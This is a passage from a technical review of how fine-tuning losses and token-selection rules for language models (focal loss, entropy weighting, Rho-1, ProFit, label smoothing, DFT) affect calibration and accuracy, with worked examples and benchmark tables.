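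Focal loss would then have little overconfidence to cancel. If a token follows 80% of the time and has only one alternative, we should expect a model pretrained with γ = 2 to give it a probability of about 0.63, with no overfitting to raise it again. The 8-layer network, which was best calibrated with plain log loss, is probably a closer guide to pretraining than the 110-layer one.

Fine-tuning is more like the image experiments, because the datasets are much smaller and training may repeat them. For example, *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes models with 1 and 3 billion parameters for three passes over collections of stories and programming problems. Each prompt may appear with only one response, which a large model can start to memorise. Focal loss could then improve calibration if log loss had made the model overconfident.

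But log loss doesn't always have that effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares how concentrated a model's answers are with how concentrated they should be. It measures concentration by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a single token, this is the sum of the squared probabilities, or 0.38 in the treaty example. If the model's collision probability divided by the target's is above 1, the model's answers are too similar to each other.

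They trained 100 small language models at each of 100 sample sizes on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. With limited data, the ratio could be above or below 1, depending partly on the predictions the model started from. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to public opinion surveys. Three began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1 under plain log loss.

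Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's. A model that gets close enough to the minimum of log loss on the target distribution must therefore have about the right concentration. Focal loss doesn't guarantee this, since at its optimum for γ = 2, the ratio in the treaty example is 0.92 no matter how much data the model is trained on. If a fine-tuned model already spreads its answers too widely, focal loss is likely to make this worse.

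Researchers have mostly used focal loss in language models for reasons other than calibration. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) wanted to make fine-tuned models' responses more varied. They suspected that the responses become similar because the model learns too little from rare patterns in the new data and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. They used focal loss to address the first problem and combined it with an existing method, GEM, to address the second.

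GEM computes the log loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, proportional to p^(1/β) for some β below 1. This loss is lowest when the sharpened copy matches the data distribution q, so the model's own optimal probabilities are flatter than the data, proportional to q^β. The combined loss, named TOFU for "tempered focal", multiplies GEM's update by the effective weight φ under stop-gradient. With β = 0.7 and γ = 1, the optimum in the treaty context would be about 0.43 for "Paris", 0.25 for "Vienna" and 0.32 for "an", compared with 0.45, 0.24 and 0.31 for GEM alone.

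Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example responses, and asked them to continue short stories. They scored how much wording continuations of the same story shared, from 0 to 100. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the overlap was 11 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with log loss raised it to 23, with focal loss to 17 and with TOFU to 13. Another model rated the quality of the continuations at 3.9 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 4.8 after log loss, 4.7 after focal loss and 4.6 after TOFU.

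Focal loss has a flatter optimum than log loss, so we would expect this increase in variety, but variety alone doesn't measure calibration. The example responses in Alpaca may be less varied than text from pretraining, so a model that matches them could have a higher overlap than the original model. We would need to compare confidence with accuracy on held-out responses to tell whether focal loss brought the probabilities closer to the data or made them too flat. Klypa and Cherednichenko reported accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks, where TOFU scored about the same as log loss, but they did not report ECE.

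Flatter predictions may make a single answer less accurate, even though the added variety helps when a model is sampled several times. On GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned with TOFU found at least one correct solution to 88% of the problems, compared with 82% after log loss. But only 47% of its individual attempts were correct, compared with 60% after log loss.

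The image results therefore support trying focal loss in fine-tuning only if a model trained with log loss is overconfident on held-out data. Choosing γ also requires held-out data. γ probably needs to be larger with more passes over the training data, a larger model or a smaller dataset, and a value that suits one run may make the model underconfident in the next.

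## Does training on selected or uncertain tokens keep a model calibrated?

Some methods concentrate training where the model is unsure what comes next, and some skip part of the text. The true probabilities stay optimal if each token's weight in the loss depends only on the model's whole predicted distribution and training treats the weight as a constant, but usually not if the weight depends on how well the model predicted the actual next token.

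### Weighting by entropy

Fine-tuning on one subject often makes a model worse at others. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute most of this forgetting to "confident conflicts", where the model is nearly certain of one token but the training text has a different one. For example, the model may expect "ball" where the text has "truncated icosahedron". Many of the conflicts they found were specific names, rare technical terms or noise.

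The method, EAFT, multiplies each token's log loss by the entropy of the predicted distribution. It computes the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens and divides it by 3, roughly its maximum, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. In the treaty example, a model with p = q has an entropy of 1.03, so the weight is 0.34 whichever token comes next.

Under stop-gradient, a weight w multiplies the ordinary log-loss update without changing its direction, as Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, show for token weights in general. If w is the same for every possible target, the average change in the score of token x is proportional to

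w × (q(x) − p(x)).

This is zero for every token when p = q, even though w changes during training. DFT's weight differs between target tokens, so it doesn't factor out, and the updates cancel at some p other than q.

Entropy weights also avoid one problem that fixed context weights cause in small models. If a model has to make the same prediction in two contexts, both get the same entropy weight, so the weighting doesn't move the shared prediction away from the calibrated average. But contexts with different predictions can still compete for the model's limited capacity, and the uncertain ones have more influence.

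### Confident mistakes

Entropy weights don't change the optimum, but they can make training very slow to reach it. Suppose the model starts with 0.98 on "Vienna" and 0.01 on each of the other two tokens. Its entropy is 0.11, which gives a weight of 0.037, so the average update to the score of "Paris" is 27 times smaller than with log loss. This update is still about six times larger than with DFT, and it grows as the model becomes less certain.

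If a model gave the three tokens equal probabilities, the weight would be 0.37, ten times as large. Training therefore corrects underconfidence faster than overconfidence, and if it stops early, the remaining errors are more likely to be overconfident. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT can preserve a model's confident errors and advise against using it to correct outdated facts.

The same slowdown could help when training repeats a small dataset. If a model already gives the target 0.99 and one other token 0.01, the update is about 50 times smaller under EAFT than under log loss. This should slow the rise in confidence that comes with memorisation, much as focal loss does, but without moving the optimum. Diao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning drove the loss on low-entropy tokens towards zero, whereas EAFT kept it stable. They did not measure calibration, so it is unclear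 whether EAFT mainly prevented overconfidence or preserved old mistakes.

### Why stop-gradient matters for entropy weights

If training also differentiates the entropy weight, the model can reduce its loss by becoming more certain, whether or not it is right. The average loss in a context is the entropy of the model's predicted distribution p times the average log loss. As the model approaches certainty about any token, the entropy falls to zero faster than the log loss grows, so their product approaches zero.

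In the treaty example, a model that matches the true probabilities (p = q) has an average EAFT loss of 0.35. A model that gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.98 has an average loss of 0.14, even though "Vienna" follows just 20% of the time. Training would also move a model away from the true probabilities. At p = q the log loss has no slope, but the entropy does. A step that lowers the entropy raises the score of "Paris" and lowers the scores of "Vienna" and "an", in the proportions +0.168, −0.116 and −0.052.

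Diao and colleagues' formula does not mark the weight as a constant. The developer ymxyll (2026), in *add support for EAFT loss*, proposed an implementation for the training library ms-swift that computes the entropy without tracking gradients, which amounts to stop-gradient. Implementing the formula as printed, without this step, would give an improper loss.

### What entropy weighting achieved

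Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct for ten passes over 19,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and average scores on three general ones.

| Training | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 81.1 |
| Log loss | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| DFT | 63.5 | 78.1 |
| EAFT | 69.3 | 80.1 |

Training with EAFT matched training with log loss on mathematics, and it lost one point on the general benchmarks, while log loss lost almost five. The reported scores of all the trained models may be too high, because Diao and colleagues chose which saved version of each to report partly by its average score on these same benchmarks.

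They also tried a hard cut-off that drops the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy. The resulting loss is also proper, because in any given context it keeps either every possible next token or none. The cut-off prevented forgetting too, but the mathematics score fell to 65.6. A model that is confidently wrong in a dropped context gets no direct correction there, whereas EAFT still provides a little.

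An earlier experiment used a different cut-off, dropping tokens only if they were in the lowest 15% for both entropy and target probability. This cut-off nearly eliminated forgetting, but it makes the loss improper. Where the model is nearly certain of "Paris", it would keep "Paris" as a training target and drop "Vienna", so the model would never learn that "Vienna" can also follow.

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, score tokens by entropy or log loss to save computation in pretraining. They run each sequence of 1,024 tokens through only the first few layers of the model and drop the sequences with the lowest average score. They then run the full model on the rest and leave the lowest-scoring tokens out of the loss. They tried dropping 5%, 10% and 20% at each stage.

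When entropy is the selection score, dropping individual tokens leaves p = q optimal. Dropping whole sequences may not, because a sequence's average entropy also depends on the text after the token being predicted. For example, if filtering kept 95% of the sequences that continue with "Paris" or "Vienna" but only 85% of those that continue with "an", the optimal probability of "an" would be 0.28 instead of 0.30. The real effect is probably smaller, since one word usually has little effect on an average over 1,024 tokens.

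Models with 124 million parameters averaged 39.0% on nine benchmarks with the entropy rule and 38.5% with ordinary training, a difference that could be due to chance. ESLM more clearly reduced computation. Its versions generally reached a target validation loss with fewer arithmetic operations than ordinary training, in one case 22.5% fewer. But it took about twice as long on the researchers' hardware, which handles irregular selections of tokens inefficiently.

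### Keeping the tokens with the highest loss

ESLM's other version scores tokens by their log loss, so it drops the targets that the model predicted best. Bal and colleagues write that this helps a model "correct overconfident mistakes and calibrate uncertainty". The selection does emphasise confident mistakes, but calibration also requires training on the targets that the model predicted well, because they keep a justified 70% prediction from falling below 70%.

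Suppose training counts a token only if its target confidence is below 0.4. For a model with p = q in the treaty example, "Vienna" and "an" count but "Paris" does not, so nothing raises the score of "Paris" and the other two tokens push it down. Once its probability falls below 0.4, "Paris" counts again and its probability rises. It therefore settles at 0.4, where training in effect counts about two thirds of its occurrences. The other two tokens divide the remaining 0.6 in their true ratio of 2 to 3, which gives

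0.40 for "Paris", 0.24 for "Vienna" and 0.36 for "an".

The rule caps the probability of common tokens, making the model underconfident in them. If only two tokens can come next, with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a model that starts at those values moves to 0.6 and 0.4. Neither token then counts towards the loss, so training stops in that context.

Bal and colleagues interpret the high-loss rule as a game in which an adversary selects the hardest tokens and the model learns to predict them. Training this way may make a model more robust where it is weakest, but it also changes the frequencies the model learns, because the adversary removes common continuations more often than rare ones.

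In practice, the cap is probably much higher than 0.4, because ESLM drops only the best-predicted 5% to 20% of tokens, and in ordinary text the model gives many of these a probability close to 1. If the cap were 0.98, the model would underestimate a token with a true probability of 0.995 by 1.5 percentage points. This would barely affect that token's calibration, but the other continuations would have a combined probability of 2% instead of 0.5%, which is four times too high.

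The high-loss version averaged 39.4% on the nine benchmarks. In their main results, Bal and colleagues report accuracy, computation and validation loss, but not calibration error. Both versions matched or improved on the validation loss of ordinary training. Validation loss is a proper score, so a large distortion of the probabilities would probably have raised it.

### Rho-1 and the reference model

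A token can have a high loss because it is noise or because the text could reasonably continue in several ways. If "Vienna" follows "The treaty was signed in" 20% of the time, even a perfect model has a loss of 1.61 when it appears. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) used a second model to help identify tokens worth learning.

Lin and colleagues first tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens while they continued to train TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on mathematical web pages. The loss fell notably for only 26% of the tokens. It stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. They suggest that the tokens whose loss stayed high are inherently unpredictable.

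Rho-1 then selects tokens in three steps:

1. Train a reference model on a small, carefully chosen dataset.
2. Use the reference model to compute the loss on every token in the larger training corpus.
3. In each batch, subtract this reference loss from the current model's loss, and train only on the tokens with the largest differences.

Lin and colleagues kept the top 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and the top 70% for Mistral 7B. If b(x) is the reference model's probability for the target and p(x) is the current model's, the difference, or excess loss, is

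ln(b(x)/p(x)).

A token x passes a threshold t if log(b(x)/p(x)) is at least t, where p(x) is the probability the model gives the token and b(x) is the probability the reference model gives it. This is the same as p(x) ≤ c × b(x), where c = exp(−t), so a token counts toward the loss only until its probability reaches c times the reference model's. The value of c changes from batch to batch because the rule fixes the share of tokens to keep, not the threshold.

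Suppose c is 1.2 and the reference model predicts 0.3 for "Paris", 0.3 for "Vienna" and 0.4 for "an". The caps are then 0.36, 0.36 and 0.48. At the optimum, the model gives "Paris" 0.36 and splits the remaining 0.64 between the other two in their true ratio, with 0.26 for "Vienna" and 0.38 for "an". The model is underconfident in "Paris" because the reference model gave it too little probability. If b = q, the caps would be above the true probabilities and the optimum would be correct.

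When c is below 1, training in a context can stop before the model reaches q. Once every possible next token has at least c times its reference probability, none counts towards the loss. Many predictions satisfy this condition, so the result depends partly on where the model started.

The cap can help filter out noise. If a stray piece of formatting often follows a sentence on web pages but never in the curated text, the reference model gives it almost no probability, and the cap keeps the trained model from learning it. A developer might want this, but the trained model is then not calibrated to the web pages. It may not match the curated text either, because the cap limits how far a token's probability can rise above the reference model's but not how far it can fall below.

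On nine mathematics tasks, TinyLlama averaged 38.1% accuracy with Rho-1 and 21.6% with ordinary continued training. Mistral averaged 66.2% and 55.8%, respectively. Much of the gain over ordinary training may come from the reference model's data, which included synthetic problems written by GPT models. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model, TinyLlama's gain was at most 3.3 points on a similar set of tasks.

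In one version of that experiment, Lin and colleagues selected tokens only by the entropy of the reference model's predictions. Selection then depends only on the context, so the true probabilities still minimize the expected loss. Selecting by entropy raised average accuracy from 21.5% to 23.0%, compared with 23.9% for selecting by the reference model's loss and 24.8% for using only tokens that both rules selected. Their main evaluations measure accuracy and loss, not calibration.

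### Dropping the tokens that the model finds unlikely

*ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reverses ESLM's high-loss rule by training on a token only if its target confidence is above a fixed threshold. Liu and colleagues argue that an answer can be worded in many ways, and that fine-tuning on a single example makes the model memorise one of them. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to mark which tokens in a set of answers carried the reasoning, and found that these tended to have higher probabilities than interchangeable wording.

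The difference was statistically significant, which shows that the two groups have different distributions but not that a low probability reliably identifies unimportant wording. In the treaty example, "Vienna" has the lowest probability of the three tokens, even though the place where the treaty was signed is the important fact in the sentence.

With a threshold of 0.25, a model that starts with p = q trains on "Paris" and "an" but not on "Vienna". Every occurrence of "Paris" or "an" lowers the probability of "Vienna", and nothing raises it. The model settles at 0.625 for "Paris", 0.375 for "an" and 0 for "Vienna". "Paris" and "an" keep their true ratio of 5 to 3, whereas DFT would give all the probability to "Paris". But the model is overconfident in both, and no later rescaling can recover the true probability of "Vienna".

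The same threshold can lead to very different results from other starting points:

| Starting probabilities ("Paris", "Vienna", "an") | Tokens that count at first | Where training settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | "Paris" and "an" | 0.625, 0, 0.375 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | "Paris" | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | "Vienna" | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, with 0.40 on tokens that never follow | None | No direct training |

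In the second row, a moderately overconfident model becomes certain. In the third, the model becomes certain of a token that follows 20% of the time. In the last, the model learns nothing from this context, however many examples it sees. Stop-gradient makes no difference here, because a weight of 0 or 1 is constant except at the threshold.

When a dataset contains several continuations of the same context, a probability threshold removes the rarer ones, which conflicts with Liu and colleagues' aim of respecting the many ways to word an answer. Their argument is stronger when each prompt has only one example answer. Fine-tuning on three answers per prompt did not consistently improve their results.

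ProFit scored well on accuracy when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 examples. Its average across five benchmarks was 52.3%, compared with 50.3% for DFT, 41.4% for log loss and 40.9% before fine-tuning. Log loss did badly largely because it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, from 82.5% to 55.4%, while ProFit raised it to 87.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, ProFit's average was only 0.3 points above that of log loss.

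Performance on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell slightly as the threshold rose. Liu and colleagues think this is because some rare named entities fell below the threshold. A confidence threshold can therefore act partly as an entity mask, even though it doesn't depend on whether a token belongs to a name. When Liu and colleagues trained only on the tokens below the threshold, accuracy stayed below that of ordinary fine-tuning. This does not contradict ESLM's results, because ESLM drops only the easiest tokens and keeps at least 80% at each stage.

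Li and colleagues' family of confidence-weighted losses includes the equivalent of DFT. They also tested log loss on only the target tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.2. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% with this cut-off, 36.5% with the DFT-like loss and 22.7% with plain log loss. In the treaty example, "Vienna" has a probability of exactly 0.2 when p = q. If its probability fell below that, training in this context would stop raising it and would push it towards zero.

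Like DFT, these cut-offs remove valid alternatives along with mistakes, so the accuracy gains do not show whether calibration improved. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured calibration in their main experiments.

### Which tokens survive?

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, wanted to select tokens without training a separate reference model. They compare the current model with an earlier version of itself, such as the model before fine-tuning. If h(x) is the earlier model's probability for the target, part of the token's score is

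ln(p(x)/h(x)).

ssToken keeps the tokens with the highest scores, so it favours those whose probability has risen. The current model is in the top half of this ratio, whereas in Rho-1's excess loss it is in the bottom half. Rho-1 stops training a token once its probability is high enough relative to the reference model, but ssToken tends to continue training a token because its probability has already risen.

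Suppose the earlier model gave "Paris" 0.3, "Vienna" 0.4 and "an" 0.3, and the current model has reached the true probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If training keeps only tokens whose probability has not fallen, it drops "Vienna", whose score is negative because its probability was corrected from 0.4 to 0.2. Further training then moves the model away from the true probabilities, to 0.625 for "Paris", 0 for "Vienna" and 0.375 for "an".

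At the start of training, the two versions of the model are identical, so every token has the same score on this measure. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes early selection nearly random. Any token whose probability happens to rise first has an advantage in later selection. They suggest updating the earlier version during training, which would limit this advantage because the comparison would then cover only recent changes.

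The other part of the score measures the attention from the target token to the prompt. It allows a token to be selected even if its probability has not risen, but it also depends on which token came next. For example, a city named in the prompt might score higher than one that is not, so this part can distort the probabilities too. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, ssToken improved benchmark performance by up to 4.3% over fine-tuning on all tokens.

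Using a frozen model to select tokens can keep the selection from narrowing during training. In PriFT's medical experiments, Wang and colleagues also selected half of the tokens to train on, using either the model being trained or its frozen starting version. The table shows average accuracy on three medical benchmarks.

| Half of the tokens kept | Chosen by the model in training | Chosen by the frozen model |
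|---|---|---|
| Highest target probability | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| Lowest target probability | 33.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest entropy | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| Lowest entropy | 24.3 | 27.4 |

Accuracy was 31.4% before fine-tuning and 33.4% after training on all tokens. Keeping the least probable half of the tokens worked better than keeping the most probable half, the opposite of ProFit's result. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a model's own confidence is a better guide in subjects where the model is already strong. Keeping the least probable half also gave higher accuracy than keeping the highest-entropy half, even though, of these two methods, only keeping the highest-entropy half leaves the true probabilities optimal.

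The frozen model gave better accuracy with all four rules. With a frozen probability threshold, a token that counts at the start keeps counting, so early changes in the model's confidence can't remove it. But a token that starts below the threshold never counts, and its optimal probability is zero wherever another possible next token counts.

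## What has been measured in fine-tuned language models?

Fine-tuning on plain log loss often makes a language model overconfident, even though log loss is a proper scoring rule. The right baseline for Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) is therefore an ordinary fine-tuned model rather than a perfectly calibrated one. Researchers have found that DFT can greatly raise accuracy and makes predictions much sharper, but we can't tell from either result whether the extra confidence is justified.

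### Overconfidence after ordinary fine-tuning

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) compared released models with and without instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with example responses. The tuned versions were visibly more overconfident on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. This comparison can't isolate the effect of log loss, because developers often follow instruction tuning with training on human preferences before releasing a model.

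*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, which measured three base models before and after fine-tuning on one of two instruction datasets (OpenHermes or Tulu 3). The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on GlobalMMLU, which has the same exam questions in 42 languages. The "smoothed" columns refer to label smoothing, a change to the loss that the next part of this section explains.

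| Model | Before | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Plain fine-tuning raised ECE in all six cases, while accuracy rose by only 1 to 5 percentage points. In Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, confidence rose and accuracy did not change. Gemma's calibration worsened most. After fine-tuning on OpenHermes, its ECE was about half its error rate of 0.63, which is the ECE it would have if it were always certain.

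In the one exception, Mistral's ECE on MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options per question, fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 with either dataset.

Log loss also improved calibration in Xie and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B, but that model had already been through reinforcement learning, and they tested it on the tasks they had trained it on. The multilingual study trained on chat responses and tested on exams. Log loss rewards calibration only on the kind of text used in training, so training on chat responses doesn't guarantee calibration on exam questions.

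Both papers on label smoothing explain the damage with an upper bound on calibration error for data unlike the training data. The bound gets looser as a model's internal features become more redundant, and earlier research found that fine-tuning makes them more redundant. This hypothesis is plausible, but a looser upper bound allows a larger error without implying one.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains a model as if someone had replaced a fraction β of the next tokens with tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has K tokens, the optimum is

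p(x) = (1 − β) q(x) + β/K.

The loss is therefore improper. With β = 0.1 and Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the optimum in the treaty example assigns 0.45 to "Paris", 0.18 to "Vienna", 0.27 to "an", and the remaining 0.1 to tokens that never come next.

Huang and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their English experiments. In models fine-tuned on Tulu 3, smoothing reduced ECE on MMLU from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point.

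The optimum doesn't explain these gains. The multilingual study rescaled the scores of the answer options into probabilities that sum to 1. If we rescale the smoothed probabilities of just the plausible tokens in the treaty example the same way, we get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 again, because smoothing multiplies each of them by 0.9 and the rescaling cancels that factor.

The benefit of label smoothing probably comes from how it changes the course of training, as with focal loss in image classifiers. Log loss keeps pushing the model's confidence in the target towards 1, while label smoothing pushes it back down once it passes about 0.9. This leaves smaller gaps between the model's scores, which may persist when it answers exam questions.

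Smoothing also helped less in smaller models. In the Llama 3 family, the improvement was clear at 8 billion parameters but much smaller at 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues argue that a model with narrow internal layers and a large vocabulary can't concentrate its predictions enough to become very overconfident, so smoothing has less to correct.

### Confidence from one epoch to the next

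*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked six models, from BART Base to Qwen 2.5 14B, through fine-tuning on translation, question answering and school mathematics. It tested twelve ways of computing a confidence score for a whole answer, for a total of 216 combinations of task, model and score.

They assessed each score with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, they discarded answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracked the average quality of the rest. A PRR of 1 means the score ranks answers as well as their actual quality would, and 0 means it does no better than chance. PRR depends only on the ranking, although the researchers call it calibration. Squaring all of a model's confidences would change its ECE without changing its PRR.

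PRR fell after fine-tuning in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and rose in 104 (47 significant). This even split may not mean that fine-tuning is as likely to harm the ranking as to help it. In all 18 pairings of model and task, the change for average token entropy is nearly the same size as the change for average token probability but has the opposite sign. We would expect this if the researchers had treated high entropy as high confidence. For average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 pairings.

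The changes during training don't have this problem. In ten-epoch runs, PRR fell by as much as 0.290 between one epoch and the next. Average log probabilities rose with more epochs, whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, 51% of test answers gained confidence but lost quality between the first epoch and the end of training, while only 12% lost confidence but gained quality. Comparing two losses at a single checkpoint could therefore be misleading.

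### What confidence weights gain in accuracy

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 67,000 math problems with solutions. They found a large gain in accuracy with the loss 1 − p, which is equivalent to DFT, but part of that gain may come from how they tested the model.

They sampled the solutions at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A sharper model has an advantage here because it picks its most probable token more often. Lowering the temperature gives any model some of the same advantage without training. The table compares Li and colleagues' average accuracy, in percent, with that from two other studies that tested the same model on the same five mathematics benchmarks.

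| Source | Sampling | Before | Log loss | DFT or 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | temperature 1 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| *Probability-Entropy Calibration* | temperature 1 | 15.1 | 23.4 | 34.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.9 |

Top-p 0.8 means sampling only from the most likely tokens that together hold 80% of the probability. With these sharper settings, DFT's advantage over log loss shrinks from more than 11 points to 2. The studies also used different learning rates and possibly different prompts, so we can't determine from the table exactly how much of the gain comes from sharpening. But the untrained model's score differs by more than 13 points between the two kinds of sampling, about as much as DFT appeared to add in Li and colleagues' test.

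Sharpening may not explain every result. Hu and colleagues found that, with the same sharper settings, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 42.7% before training, 36.4% after log loss and 42.1% after DFT. In this case, DFT mostly avoided the harm that log loss caused.

The sampling temperature also complicates Li and colleagues' main conclusion, that confidence weights help where a model is already strong. They sampled at a temperature of 1 in mathematics but always chose the top-ranked token for medical questions and puzzles. Sharpening can't change the top-ranked token if it keeps the tokens in the same order. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 33.6% with log loss and 33.8% with 1 − p, and we can't tell whether the scores are so close because of the subject or because of how the tokens were chosen.

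Better evidence for the paper's conclusion comes from a test that varied model size and changed only the training settings to match. A judge compared how models trained with each loss answered general requests. After correction for answer length, the model trained with 1 − p won 41% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion.

### Failure on unfamiliar material

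Qwen2.5-7B solved none of the puzzles made of drawn letters before training, 35.2% after training with log loss, and none after training with the weighted loss 1 − p. Its score for partial similarity to the correct answer was 45 before training, and it rose to 82 with log loss but fell to 10 with 1 − p.

Each puzzle has one correct answer, so both losses have the same optimum. But if a correct token starts at a probability of 0.01, its updates are 100 times smaller with the 1 − p loss than with log loss.

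The fall in similarity may have another cause. A model that can't yet read the drawings has to make nearly the same prediction for all of them. Under log loss, it learns how common each letter is, so every letter keeps some probability while the model learns to tell the drawings apart. With 1 − p as the loss, the best shared prediction puts all the probability on the most common letter, and the updates for the other letters shrink as their probabilities fall.

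Li and colleagues found a milder version of this failure in seven languages with little training data, including Yoruba, Zulu and Nepali. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 7.1% on exam questions before training, 11.5% after training with the 1 − p loss, and 16.1% after training with log loss.

### Why noisy labels break log loss

The largest gap in the other direction was on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Li and colleagues trained on about 5,000 questions for one epoch, first with the original labels and then after adding what they call small amounts of label noise.

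| Model | Before | Log loss, clean | 1 − p, clean | Log loss, noisy | 1 − p, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |

The optimum of each loss can't explain the results with noisy labels on its own. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the three incorrect options. The optimum of log loss then assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct option and about 0.07 to each of the others. A model at this optimum would answer every question correctly if it chose the top-ranked option, and 80% if it sampled. An accuracy of 27%, close to guessing, would require almost random labels.

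The size of individual updates is a more likely cause. Suppose a model already gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 and each wrong option 0.033. With log loss, the update to the target's score is 0.1 when the label is right and 0.97 when it is wrong, so a wrong label has almost ten times the effect of a right one. With 1 − p as the loss, the updates are 0.09 and 0.03, so a wrong label has about a third of the effect of a right one.

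At the optimum, the many small updates from good labels balance the few large ones from bad labels. A short training run may end before reaching that balance, and large updates in conflicting directions could damage the model before then. Repeating the experiment at several learning rates, with a known share of wrong labels, would test this explanation.

DFT might also improve calibration in this case, because when wrong labels are common and each question has one right answer, certainty can be closer to the truth than the frequencies in the data. At the optimum of log loss, the model in the example is calibrated to the noisy labels, but it would be underconfident by 20 percentage points on correctly labelled test questions. A model trained with the loss 1 − p that was always certain and right 91.6% of the time would have an ECE of 0.084.

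### How much sharper the predictions become

Three papers tracked how DFT changes a model's predictions, and all three found strong sharpening. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* introduces RankTuner, which weights a token by comparing its rank in the model's predictions with the rank the model would expect. The paper also reports the average entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's predictions as the model solved competition problems. Ordinary fine-tuning and entropy weighting (EAFT) raised entropy slightly above that of the original model. DFT lowered it more than any other method, which the paper calls the "most aggressive entropy collapse".

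The slight rise under log loss shows that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always sharpen a model's predictions. But in the multilingual study, the average entropy of Gemma's answers almost halved after training on OpenHermes. The effect depends on the data, the model and which predictions are measured.

During training, Hu and colleagues tracked entropy, the probability of the top-ranked token, and the KL divergence from the original model. Under DFT, entropy fell quickly while the other two rose far more than under log loss.

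In their work on PriFT, which takes its loss weights from a frozen model, Wang and colleagues measured entropy on 64 held-out responses and found that a large share of the tokens had an entropy close to zero after DFT. They also compared the probabilities of held-out target tokens before and during DFT on medical questions. Early in training, the average absolute change reached about 0.18, and the correlation between the old and new probabilities fell to about 0.8.

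Low entropy doesn't prove overconfidence. Suppose a model's average confidence in its top-ranked token rises from 0.80 to 0.95. If that token is now right 95% of the time, the model is sharper and still calibrated. If it is right 82% of the time, the model is overconfident by 13 points, though its entropy could be the same as in the first case.

A result outside mathematics hints that the extra sharpness isn't always justified. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ARC-C, a science test, after fine-tuning it on mathematics. The model answered 42.3% of the questions correctly when fine-tuned with log loss but only 26.5% with DFT. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.8, so a sharper model should have done well if it ranked the right answers first. They suggest that DFT had sharpened the model too much to generalise. On GPQA, a harder science test, DFT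 scored slightly higher, with 27.9% against 25.0% for log loss.

### Several attempts at the same problem

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. It rises with k if the sampled solutions use different approaches. The table shows averages over the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source and model | k | Before | Log loss | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
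| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16 | 64.1 | 55.5 | 53.9 |
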